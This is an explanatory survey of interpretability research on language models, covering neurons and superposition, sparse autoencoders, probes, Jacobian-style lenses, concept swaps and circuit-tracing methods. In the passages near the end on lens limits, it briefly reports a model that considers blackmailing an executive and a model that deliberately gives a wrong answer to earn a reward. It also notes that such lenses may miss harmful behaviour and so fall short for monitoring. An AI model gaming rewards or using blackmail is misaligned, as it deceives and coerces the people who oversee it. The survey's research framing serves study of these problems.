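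Overlap also produces polysemantic neurons. In the example, the first hidden number is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. Rotating the three directions together would change this mixture without changing the network's output, so the mixture is arbitrary. If real neurons are like this, studying the cat-and-car neuron won't show why it responds to both cats and cars.

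However, the hidden numbers in this model don't pass through a nonlinear function, which makes them more like a transformer's residual stream than its MLP neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained another small network, with ReLU neurons in the middle, to compute absolute values, and its neurons also became polysemantic when the features were sparse enough. These experiments show that superposition can happen and can improve a network's performance. But they used invented features that were independent of each other, so they can't show whether superposition causes the confusing neurons in networks that learn from photographs or text.

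### A second look at the classic examples

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the classic examples while at OpenAI. In his essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and his colleagues misread those examples.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The original example of superposition was a circuit in the same network, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next. In 2020 the researchers thought the dog neurons were storing the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata reports that nothing in the network reads that combination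 of neurons, so storing the feature there would serve no purpose. To his knowledge, no one has published a second circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same model size and training data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

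This last result is the most damaging to the superposition account, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will mix features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. The basic toy model couldn't have produced a general car neuron, because its features had no similarities for the network to use. The V shape is less convincing by itself. Nearly any two things have something in common, so the explanation needs a test on V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. An image classifier also has a much narrower task than a language model, so its neurons could well be easier to name.

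Cammarata proposes recursive generalization in place of superposition. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then during training comes to detect others that build on earlier ones. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

### From 1.7% to 90%

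Cammarata's figure for language models is about neuron poles. Most current models use a neuron with two sets of input weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that stays close to zero for most negative numbers. The factor SiLU(g · x) acts as a gate. When the gate is open, u · x determines whether the activation is positive or negative. A negative activation reverses the direction in which the neuron pushes the residual stream. The two signs are called poles, and each can have a different function.

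Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that about 90% of the poles have one main job, though many also have minor uses related to it. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, though it is polysemantic by the usual definition. If 90% of poles had one main role and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would be clean in 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Still, the sign shows which pole is active, so treating the poles separately makes an explanation only slightly more complicated.

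The figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata found that when neurons seemed to have unrelated functions, the tools were often at fault. For example, the Titanic neuron also detects that the word "boat" is about to appear, which a tool that used only the preceding text had missed. He warns against relying too much on any single score.

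The two percentages come from different models and different tests, so they don't show that neurons became 50 times clearer between 2023 and 2026. The earlier project tested whether a description written by GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether a pole has one main job. A poor score in 2023 could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had failed to find it.

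People discussing this work tend to merge three claims. The first is that neurons are sparse, so only a small share of them matter on any given token. The second is that a short text can describe what each neuron does. The third is that researchers understand the network. A network could have very few active neurons and all of them could be hard to interpret, and people who had a description of every neuron could still be unable to explain how the network plans an essay.

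### How many neurons matter at once

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, an MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, by 2.9%.

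Sparsity is also one of the advantages researchers hoped to gain from sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are already as sparse a basis as the features those autoencoders produce.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), came from a group that posts under a pseudonym. It points out that the 92.2% result comes from one model and leaves out part of it. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, so the corrected share is larger than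 7.8% but still sparse.

The group then measured 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each one needs per token to stay within the 2.9% limit. As models grow, the share falls, but the number rises. The figures for the dense models, which have no experts, are:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
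| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share drops from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. At one description per second, a person would need more than three days without a break to read about the 286,000 neurons behind a single token of the largest model.

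The comparison across sizes sets a slightly stricter limit for large models. Their loss is lower to begin with, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller amount. For example, the limit allows a rise of 0.044 for a model with a loss of 1.5, compared with 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0. The count also includes every neuron that helps to predict the token, whether through grammar, topic, spelling or anything else, and explaining one decision may require far fewer. But even if we allow generously for both points, the large models still have far more active neurons than anyone could read through.

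### How well the descriptions work

Besides collecting the texts that activate a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the cases into modes, each a distinct job with its own connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also state that some neurons are polysemantic.

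AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality of wealth. Tigges and colleagues tested such descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its accuracy was 95% against random text.
- A model used the description to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
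- A model wrote new text from the description, and the text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because a judge needs little more than the topic to tell a passage about the 1% from a random one. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge mislabels 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge would flag about 51 of 1,000 ordinary passages, and only one of those flags would be right. A harder test would use passages about inequality that don't contain the phrase. The new text is better evidence, because a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to produce record activations. The 73% figure shows that the descriptions capture something about how strongly a neuron fires as well as when.

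The router may account for some of this clarity. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but inneratom-ai found that this holds only for the tokens the router sends them. A neuron that receives only recipes will seem to specialise in food, whatever it computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens using k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar vectors, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective.

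The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. The objection also doesn't apply to Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, because that is a dense model. And since the router is part of the network, a neuron that receives only recipes is a recipe neuron in practice. That description is correct, but it partly describes what the router does, so an explanation of the model would have to cover the router too.

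*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the results also depend on the documents the researchers used, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt itself. As Shone and Dunlap note, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. A description based on ordinary web text could be accurate for that text but fail on a jailbreak, where people would most like to rely on it.

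### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap studied polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel author fires on inputs that have little in common, so an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Its role is obvious from its output.

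In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions, as the "John" neuron does, so this result is consistent with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated things. But it suggests that the observation mattered less than people thought, because a neuron's effect in a given context is usually easy to state.

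Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons' outputs keep their meaning from layer to layer. Earlier studies suggested that a concept's representation changes between layers, in which case a person would need a new dictionary for each one. But when Shone and Dunlap moved outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is compatible with the residual stream's coordinates being arbitrary. Rotating the stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged only if the rotation were the same at every layer, so the layers can share whichever coordinates training settles on.

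### From readable neurons to a readable network

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the connections between neurons could still be hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that networks near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and the toy model could still accurately describe the stream that connects them.

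The three directions at 120° illustrate the trouble this would cause. Suppose one neuron writes along w1 and a later neuron reads along w2. Their dot product is −0.5, so the first neuron appears to inhibit the second. But if the two features never occur together, this connection never does anything, and it exists only because three directions had to fit into two dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. These weights are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, yet they can be large enough to look like part of the mechanism. Turner and colleagues, writing two months before Cammarata's essay, still describe neurons as polysemantic, but their point about connections would apply even to a network with perfectly readable parts.

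Sceptics mainly object to this step from parts to whole. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Hilton's figure is hard to interpret because there is no accepted unit for how much of a network someone understands. But it doesn't conflict with the 90%, because it concerns knowing what the parts do together rather than naming them. Cammarata himself says that his findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

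A fair test of an explanation, proposed by testingthewaters, is whether it helps us predict a model's behaviour more accurately than reading the prompt alone. An explanation of a neuron that fires on "the 1%" often fails this test, because anyone can see the phrase in the prompt. Explanations are more useful when the prompt contains no clue to what the model will do. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received further training, and that neurons could be used to steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

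## How are concepts read out of a network's activity?

The trained classifiers that did better than neurons at detecting harmful text are called probes. A probe reads a whole vector of activations at once, so it can work even if individual neurons have no meaning of their own. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept and look for something in the network that corresponds to it, as they do with probes. Or they can break the activations into pieces and then work out what each piece means, as they do with sparse autoencoders. Lenses, a newer group of methods, translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary.

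### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on examples with known labels, such as sentences in the past and present tense, and saves the activations from one layer. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the activations alone. Most probes are linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher gets a prediction for each new input and a direction, w, associated with the concept.

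The two exclusive-or networks differ in whether a probe on the hidden layer can detect the concept "both inputs are 1". In network A, the second hidden neuron is 1 in that case and 0 in all others, so a probe can detect the concept without error. In network B, the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce the same hidden activations, so the hidden layer doesn't contain the information a probe would need to tell them apart.

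However, a network can contain information that it doesn't use. If we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), to network A and give it an outgoing weight of 0, a probe can read the first input from the hidden layer with perfect accuracy. The probe couldn't do this before, because h1 and h2 have the same values for input 0, 1 as for input 1, 0. But the new neuron has no effect on the network's answers.

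A probe can also score highly by memorising its examples, if it is powerful enough. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe has low selectivity, even high accuracy on the real task is little evidence of what the network has learned.

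Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, since control tasks don't show this. In amnesic probing, Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, such as part of speech, and measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property. In the enlarged network A, the same kind of test gives a clear answer, because switching off h3 leaves every output unchanged. In a large model the result is harder to interpret, because removing a direction can damage other concepts that overlap with it, and the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

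### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only a large collection of activation vectors from one place in a model. It has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_in·h + b_in)
decoder: ĥ = W_out·z

Each column of W_out is a direction, called a dictionary entry, and z lists how strongly each entry is active. The dictionary has more entries than h has numbers, often several times more. Training tries to make this loss small:

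L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ z_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. As Barez and colleagues explain, the columns usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could make every z_i tiny and every column long, which would reduce the penalty without making fewer entries active.

In a small example, the dictionary consists of the three directions at 120° from the toy model of superposition, and h = (−1, 1.73), which is twice w2. If the encoder uses the same directions, their dot products with h are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The table compares this answer with two others for λ = 0.2.

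| Entries z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 1 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1.9, 0 | (−0.95, 1.65) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The answer 1, 3, 1 is also exact, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Only the penalty gives an answer with one active entry a lower loss than an answer with three. But the last row, which slightly understates the feature, has the lowest loss. This distortion is called shrinkage, and several later designs avoid it. For instance, a top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

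At this point the entries are only numbered directions. Researchers label each entry much as they label neurons, by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the output words it makes more likely. These labels have the same weaknesses as neuron labels, including that they depend on which text the researchers choose.

Researchers extended the method to commercial models in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Others responded to bugs in code or to deception. When the researchers held the bridge entry at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The same year, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4.

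### What goes wrong in a dictionary

Many entries are dead, meaning they never activate. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead entries at up to 10% to 50% in a poorly tuned autoencoder, and about 65% of the entries in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary were dead. Dead entries waste capacity, but they aren't misleading.

Absorption is more serious because it makes a good label wrong. Suppose an entry responds to words that start with S. It may fail to activate on "short" because another entry, specific to that word, also represents its first letter. This lowers the loss. Let the direction (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short" itself, so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). With one entry for each concept, both must be active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the entry for "short" points along the diagonal (1, 1) instead, that entry alone can reconstruct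 the activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the diagonal entry. Anyone who relied on the first entry to detect words starting with S would miss "short" without any warning.

Larger dictionaries also split entries. This helps when an entry that responds to "bank" in every sense becomes separate entries for investment banks and river banks. But the entry may instead become several entries for the bare word in different contexts, which isn't useful. No single dictionary size is correct, so the number of concepts researchers find depends partly on how many entries they allowed.

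Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than 50% of their entries, according to Barez and colleagues. If the entries were the network's own units, both autoencoders should find the same ones. Frequent, clear concepts tend to recur and rare ones don't, though broad groups of related entries are more stable. The mismatch arises partly because, when the underlying directions overlap a lot, more than one sparse combination can produce the same vector, and the reconstruction can't show which combination the network uses. One proposal is to choose between them by description length. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one valid approximation among several.

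The dictionary doesn't capture all of the activity. In Anthropic's 2024 work, the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from its dictionary, the model's predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That loss is large enough that we can't assume the missing part is noise.

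### Concepts that lie on curves

An autoencoder treats each concept as a straight direction, with the distance along it as the concept's strength. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some concepts don't have that shape. In two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. An idealised version, with the days numbered k = 0 to 6, is

day k = (cos(360°·k/7), sin(360°·k/7))

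On such a circle, "two days later" is a rotation of about 103°, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. A dictionary could reconstruct the seven points with an entry for each day, but a person who read the entries separately could not tell that they form the cycle that makes this arithmetic possible.

Anthropic described a related case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). A model that continues a text with fixed line widths must track how many characters it has written on the current line. It represents the count as a position on a curve, and each dictionary entry covers a stretch of that curve. The entries accurately describe their own stretches, but the curve is the simpler description.

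### Dictionaries against probes

In 2025 several groups tested whether autoencoder dictionaries help with tasks that probes could already do. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification datasets, in conditions chosen to favour autoencoders, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. A team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better than classifiers built on dictionary entries, and the team moved much of its effort away from autoencoders.

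Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in the same year that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe is the obvious tool if a researcher already has a concept and labelled examples of it, while a dictionary is useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. Barez and colleagues give much the same advice. This defence is reasonable, but it makes autoencoders harder to evaluate, because there is no list of correct answers for concepts nobody has thought of.

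Anthropic kept using autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but complain that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active entries, many of them "boring". So they average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest entries concern digits and arithmetic, while the strongest entry from the one trained on averages concerns wrong answers to number puzzles.

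A judge model preferred the averaged entries as a description of the turn 77% of the time. Using the entries, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with averaged entries and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Neither result shows that the network being studied relies on the entries, so they support using autoencoders to find ideas to test more than to test them.

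### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes W_U, the matrix that produces a transformer's final token scores, and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(h))

The function norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of the words the model would predict if it stopped computing early. The method makes some sense because every layer adds to the same stream, but it assumes a direction means the same thing in early layers as at the end. In early layers, the lists are mostly gibberish.

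The tuned lens corrects for this with a map at each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the other lenses do, but it can hide the intermediate steps. For example, a model asked for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, and "Mars" appears lower in the list, if at all.

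Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July, replaced the learned map with an averaged Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if one changed each number in the current vector very slightly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average

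J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all starting positions t, and every position t′ from t onward. Each layer has its own J, and the readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J·h))

Including later positions matters, because a model may look up a fact several words before it needs it. Averaging over prompts matters too, as a toy case shows. Let a vector contain two numbers: s, the strength of "spider", and q, which is 1 if the text asks about legs and 0 if it doesn't. With s between 0 and 2, suppose that the later layers compute two scores:

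spider = s
eight = 2·ReLU(s + 2q − 2)

For s = 1 and q = 1, "spider" scores 1 and "eight" scores 2, so the model answers "eight". A small increase in s raises the score of "spider" in every context, but it raises the score of "eight" only when the question is about legs. If the question is about legs in one context out of 100, the averaged derivatives for "eight" are 0.02 for s and 0.04 for q. The lens then gives "eight" a score of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, against 1 for "spider". It therefore shows the concept the model is working with, even though the model is about to output "eight".

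*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, explains the advantage over the tuned lens in similar terms. A trained map learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, including the results of computation the model hasn't done yet. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation, so it stays closer to what the vector already contains.

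### What happens when researchers swap concepts

Each token has its own J-lens direction at each layer, so researchers can use the lens to change a network's activations as well as read them. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each concept's direction is present in the activations, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the network's activity changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

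Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model computes the concept before the answer, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains a bit of "8". The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. With "France" swapped for "China", the model gives China's capital, language and continent when the prompt asks about France's. Across countries, months, animals and number words, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap.

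Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether any direction related to a concept would work as well as these. They split a model's full vector for a concept, such as a sport, into the part that a few J-lens directions can express and the remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the model had thought of one item and they swapped in another, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials using the first part alone, and in 5% using the remainder. This is the main evidence that the J-lens finds concepts a model is poised to verbalise, meaning that it could put them into words if the context called for it. They compare these concepts to the contents of the "global workspace", which in a theory from neuroscience lets many brain processes share a small amount of consciously accessible information, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

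The most direct test of the weakness of probes uses a passage in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appears in the readout whether the model is asked to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activity, the model named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in it. The information was present in all four tasks, but the model used this copy of it in only two. A probe that detected "Spanish" with perfect accuracy would have given the same result in all four and missed this difference.

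Larger interventions also harmed some tasks much more than others. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position through most of the middle layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

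The reviewer and two colleagues reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts to compute the averages. The reviewer considers the J-lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, and better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer also warns that errors in a direction matter more when researchers intervene with it than when they only read it.

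*J-Lens*, an account of a failed replication, reports that the method did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, even after a refit on more text. Its poor prediction of the next word is not surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same in their own models and attribute it to the lens's purpose. But the J-lens also did worse on the task where, according to its theory, it should do better. The strong results so far come from large models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small ones have the same organisation.

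### What the October refinement corrected

The J-lens gave mostly noise in about the first third of each model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers contained nothing the model could put into words or the lens failed to read them. *R-lens* showed that the noise came at least partly from the lens. The new method changes how derivatives are calculated backward through the network, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens found "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. The change made no difference on the smallest models tested and helped more on larger ones.

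The averaging was a second source of noise because it gives every position equal weight. Suppose nine positions each give a derivative of 1 and a tenth gives −21. The average is −1.2, so one bad position reverses the sign. In August, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposed keeping only the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives, on the view that the others are noise.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced a different method, the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. They also adopt the changes from the R-lens and filter out words that keep appearing for no good reason. The lens still uses one matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate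 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present the work as preliminary. The readouts are cleaner, but they are still lists of single tokens.

### What a list of words leaves out

A concept without a one-token name has no direction in the J-lens. In a test where a model considers blackmailing an executive, the readout contains only the fragment "black", and a person has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to cover such concepts. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, then averaged the activations at the point where it would come next. The whole word "blackmail" appears in this lens's readout, and replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" in the activations changes the nationality the model gives for a composer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens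 sometimes shows the answer too early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

How much a lens can show therefore depends partly on which concepts happen to have their own token. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. When the reviewer's group gave the model ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or verse, tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readout, often shortly before "song" or "poem". Suppressing these phrase tokens made the model worse at working out the context. An English-language model might do the same thing internally but have no single token that reveals it.

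*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens also favours features that change slowly and are closely tied to the output, so it may miss something that matters only briefly. It can also miss routine computation. When Claude breaks lines at a fixed width, it must be tracking the length of the line, but no numbers appear in the readout until someone asks for the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic and go unseen in the same way, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

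They also had an AI agent use readouts to judge 18 claims about what a model was thinking in six transcripts. With the J-lens, the agent did about as well on four of the transcripts as it did with natural-language autoencoders, which are trained models that describe activations in sentences. It did much worse on the other two. In one, the model had deliberately given a wrong answer to earn a reward, and the lens showed "reward" and "contestant", which was too vague to establish what the model was doing. The comparison favours the sentence descriptions, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used them. A model that writes descriptions can also make things up. Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and others in which agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents with only the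 transcripts.

Even with a perfect vocabulary, a list of concepts would not show how they relate to each other. A readout can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the first two led to the third. Gurnee and colleagues had to use a swap to establish that connection.

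## How can the steps of a network's computation be traced?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" established a link between an intermediate concept and the answer. To explain the full path from prompt to output, researchers also have to find what led to "spider" and what else in the network contributed to the answer.

### Which parts of the input mattered

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel of a picture by the size of a derivative, which measures how much the score for "zebra" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers had such maps by 2014. Barez and colleagues note that later debates about whether attention patterns explain a transformer echoed the earlier ones about saliency.

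Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a network, the inputs start at a baseline, such as all zeros, and switch to their real values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the network's output when that input switches, averaged over every possible order.

For exclusive-or with the inputs 1 and 1, whichever input is changed from 0 to 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Each input goes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The scores correctly add up to the total change in the output, which is zero, but they make both inputs look irrelevant even though the output depends on both.

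Shapley values also can't distinguish network A, which counts, from network B, which compares, because they are calculated only from outputs, and the two networks have the same outputs on all four inputs. A saliency map can't distinguish them at the inputs 0.8 and 0 either, because every derivative has size 1 in both networks. The derivative for the second input does differ in sign (+1 in A, −1 in B), which suggests that the networks use different procedures, but someone would still have to look inside to find out what those procedures are.

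### Switching parts off and exchanging them

Researchers interfere with an internal part of a network to learn what it does. The simplest way is ablation, which sets the part's activation to zero or another fixed value. In network A, the second hidden neuron, h2, is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean over the four possible input pairs is 0.25.

| x1, x2 | Intact output | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to 0.25 |
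|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

With h2 set to zero, the network adds its inputs, so the neuron normally turns a total of 2 into 0. Setting h2 to its mean makes every answer wrong, even for the three inputs where the neuron normally does nothing, so zero is the more informative replacement here. In a large network, however, a part may rarely have a value of zero, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would. Arora and colleagues therefore use the mean for their main tests.

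Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. It works best with two inputs that differ in only one way, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". A researcher saves the activations from the first run and inserts them into the second, one at a time. Activations that move the prediction from "is" towards "are" carry information about whether the subject is plural. Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to look for stored facts, is a form of patching in which one input is a noisy copy of the other.

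The parts with the largest effects, and the connections between them, are a candidate circuit. To test it, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. Let m be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Arora and colleagues then calculate

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m intact − m with everything ablated)

If m is 4 in the intact network, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. Researchers also run the reverse test, in which they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. The same formula then gives a figure called completeness, which is 0 for a perfect circuit. Without this second test, a circuit could be mistaken for the whole mechanism when other parts of the network can do the same job. Both figures measure whether the chosen parts account for m, not whether anyone has described the circuit correctly.

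### A transformer that adds on a circle

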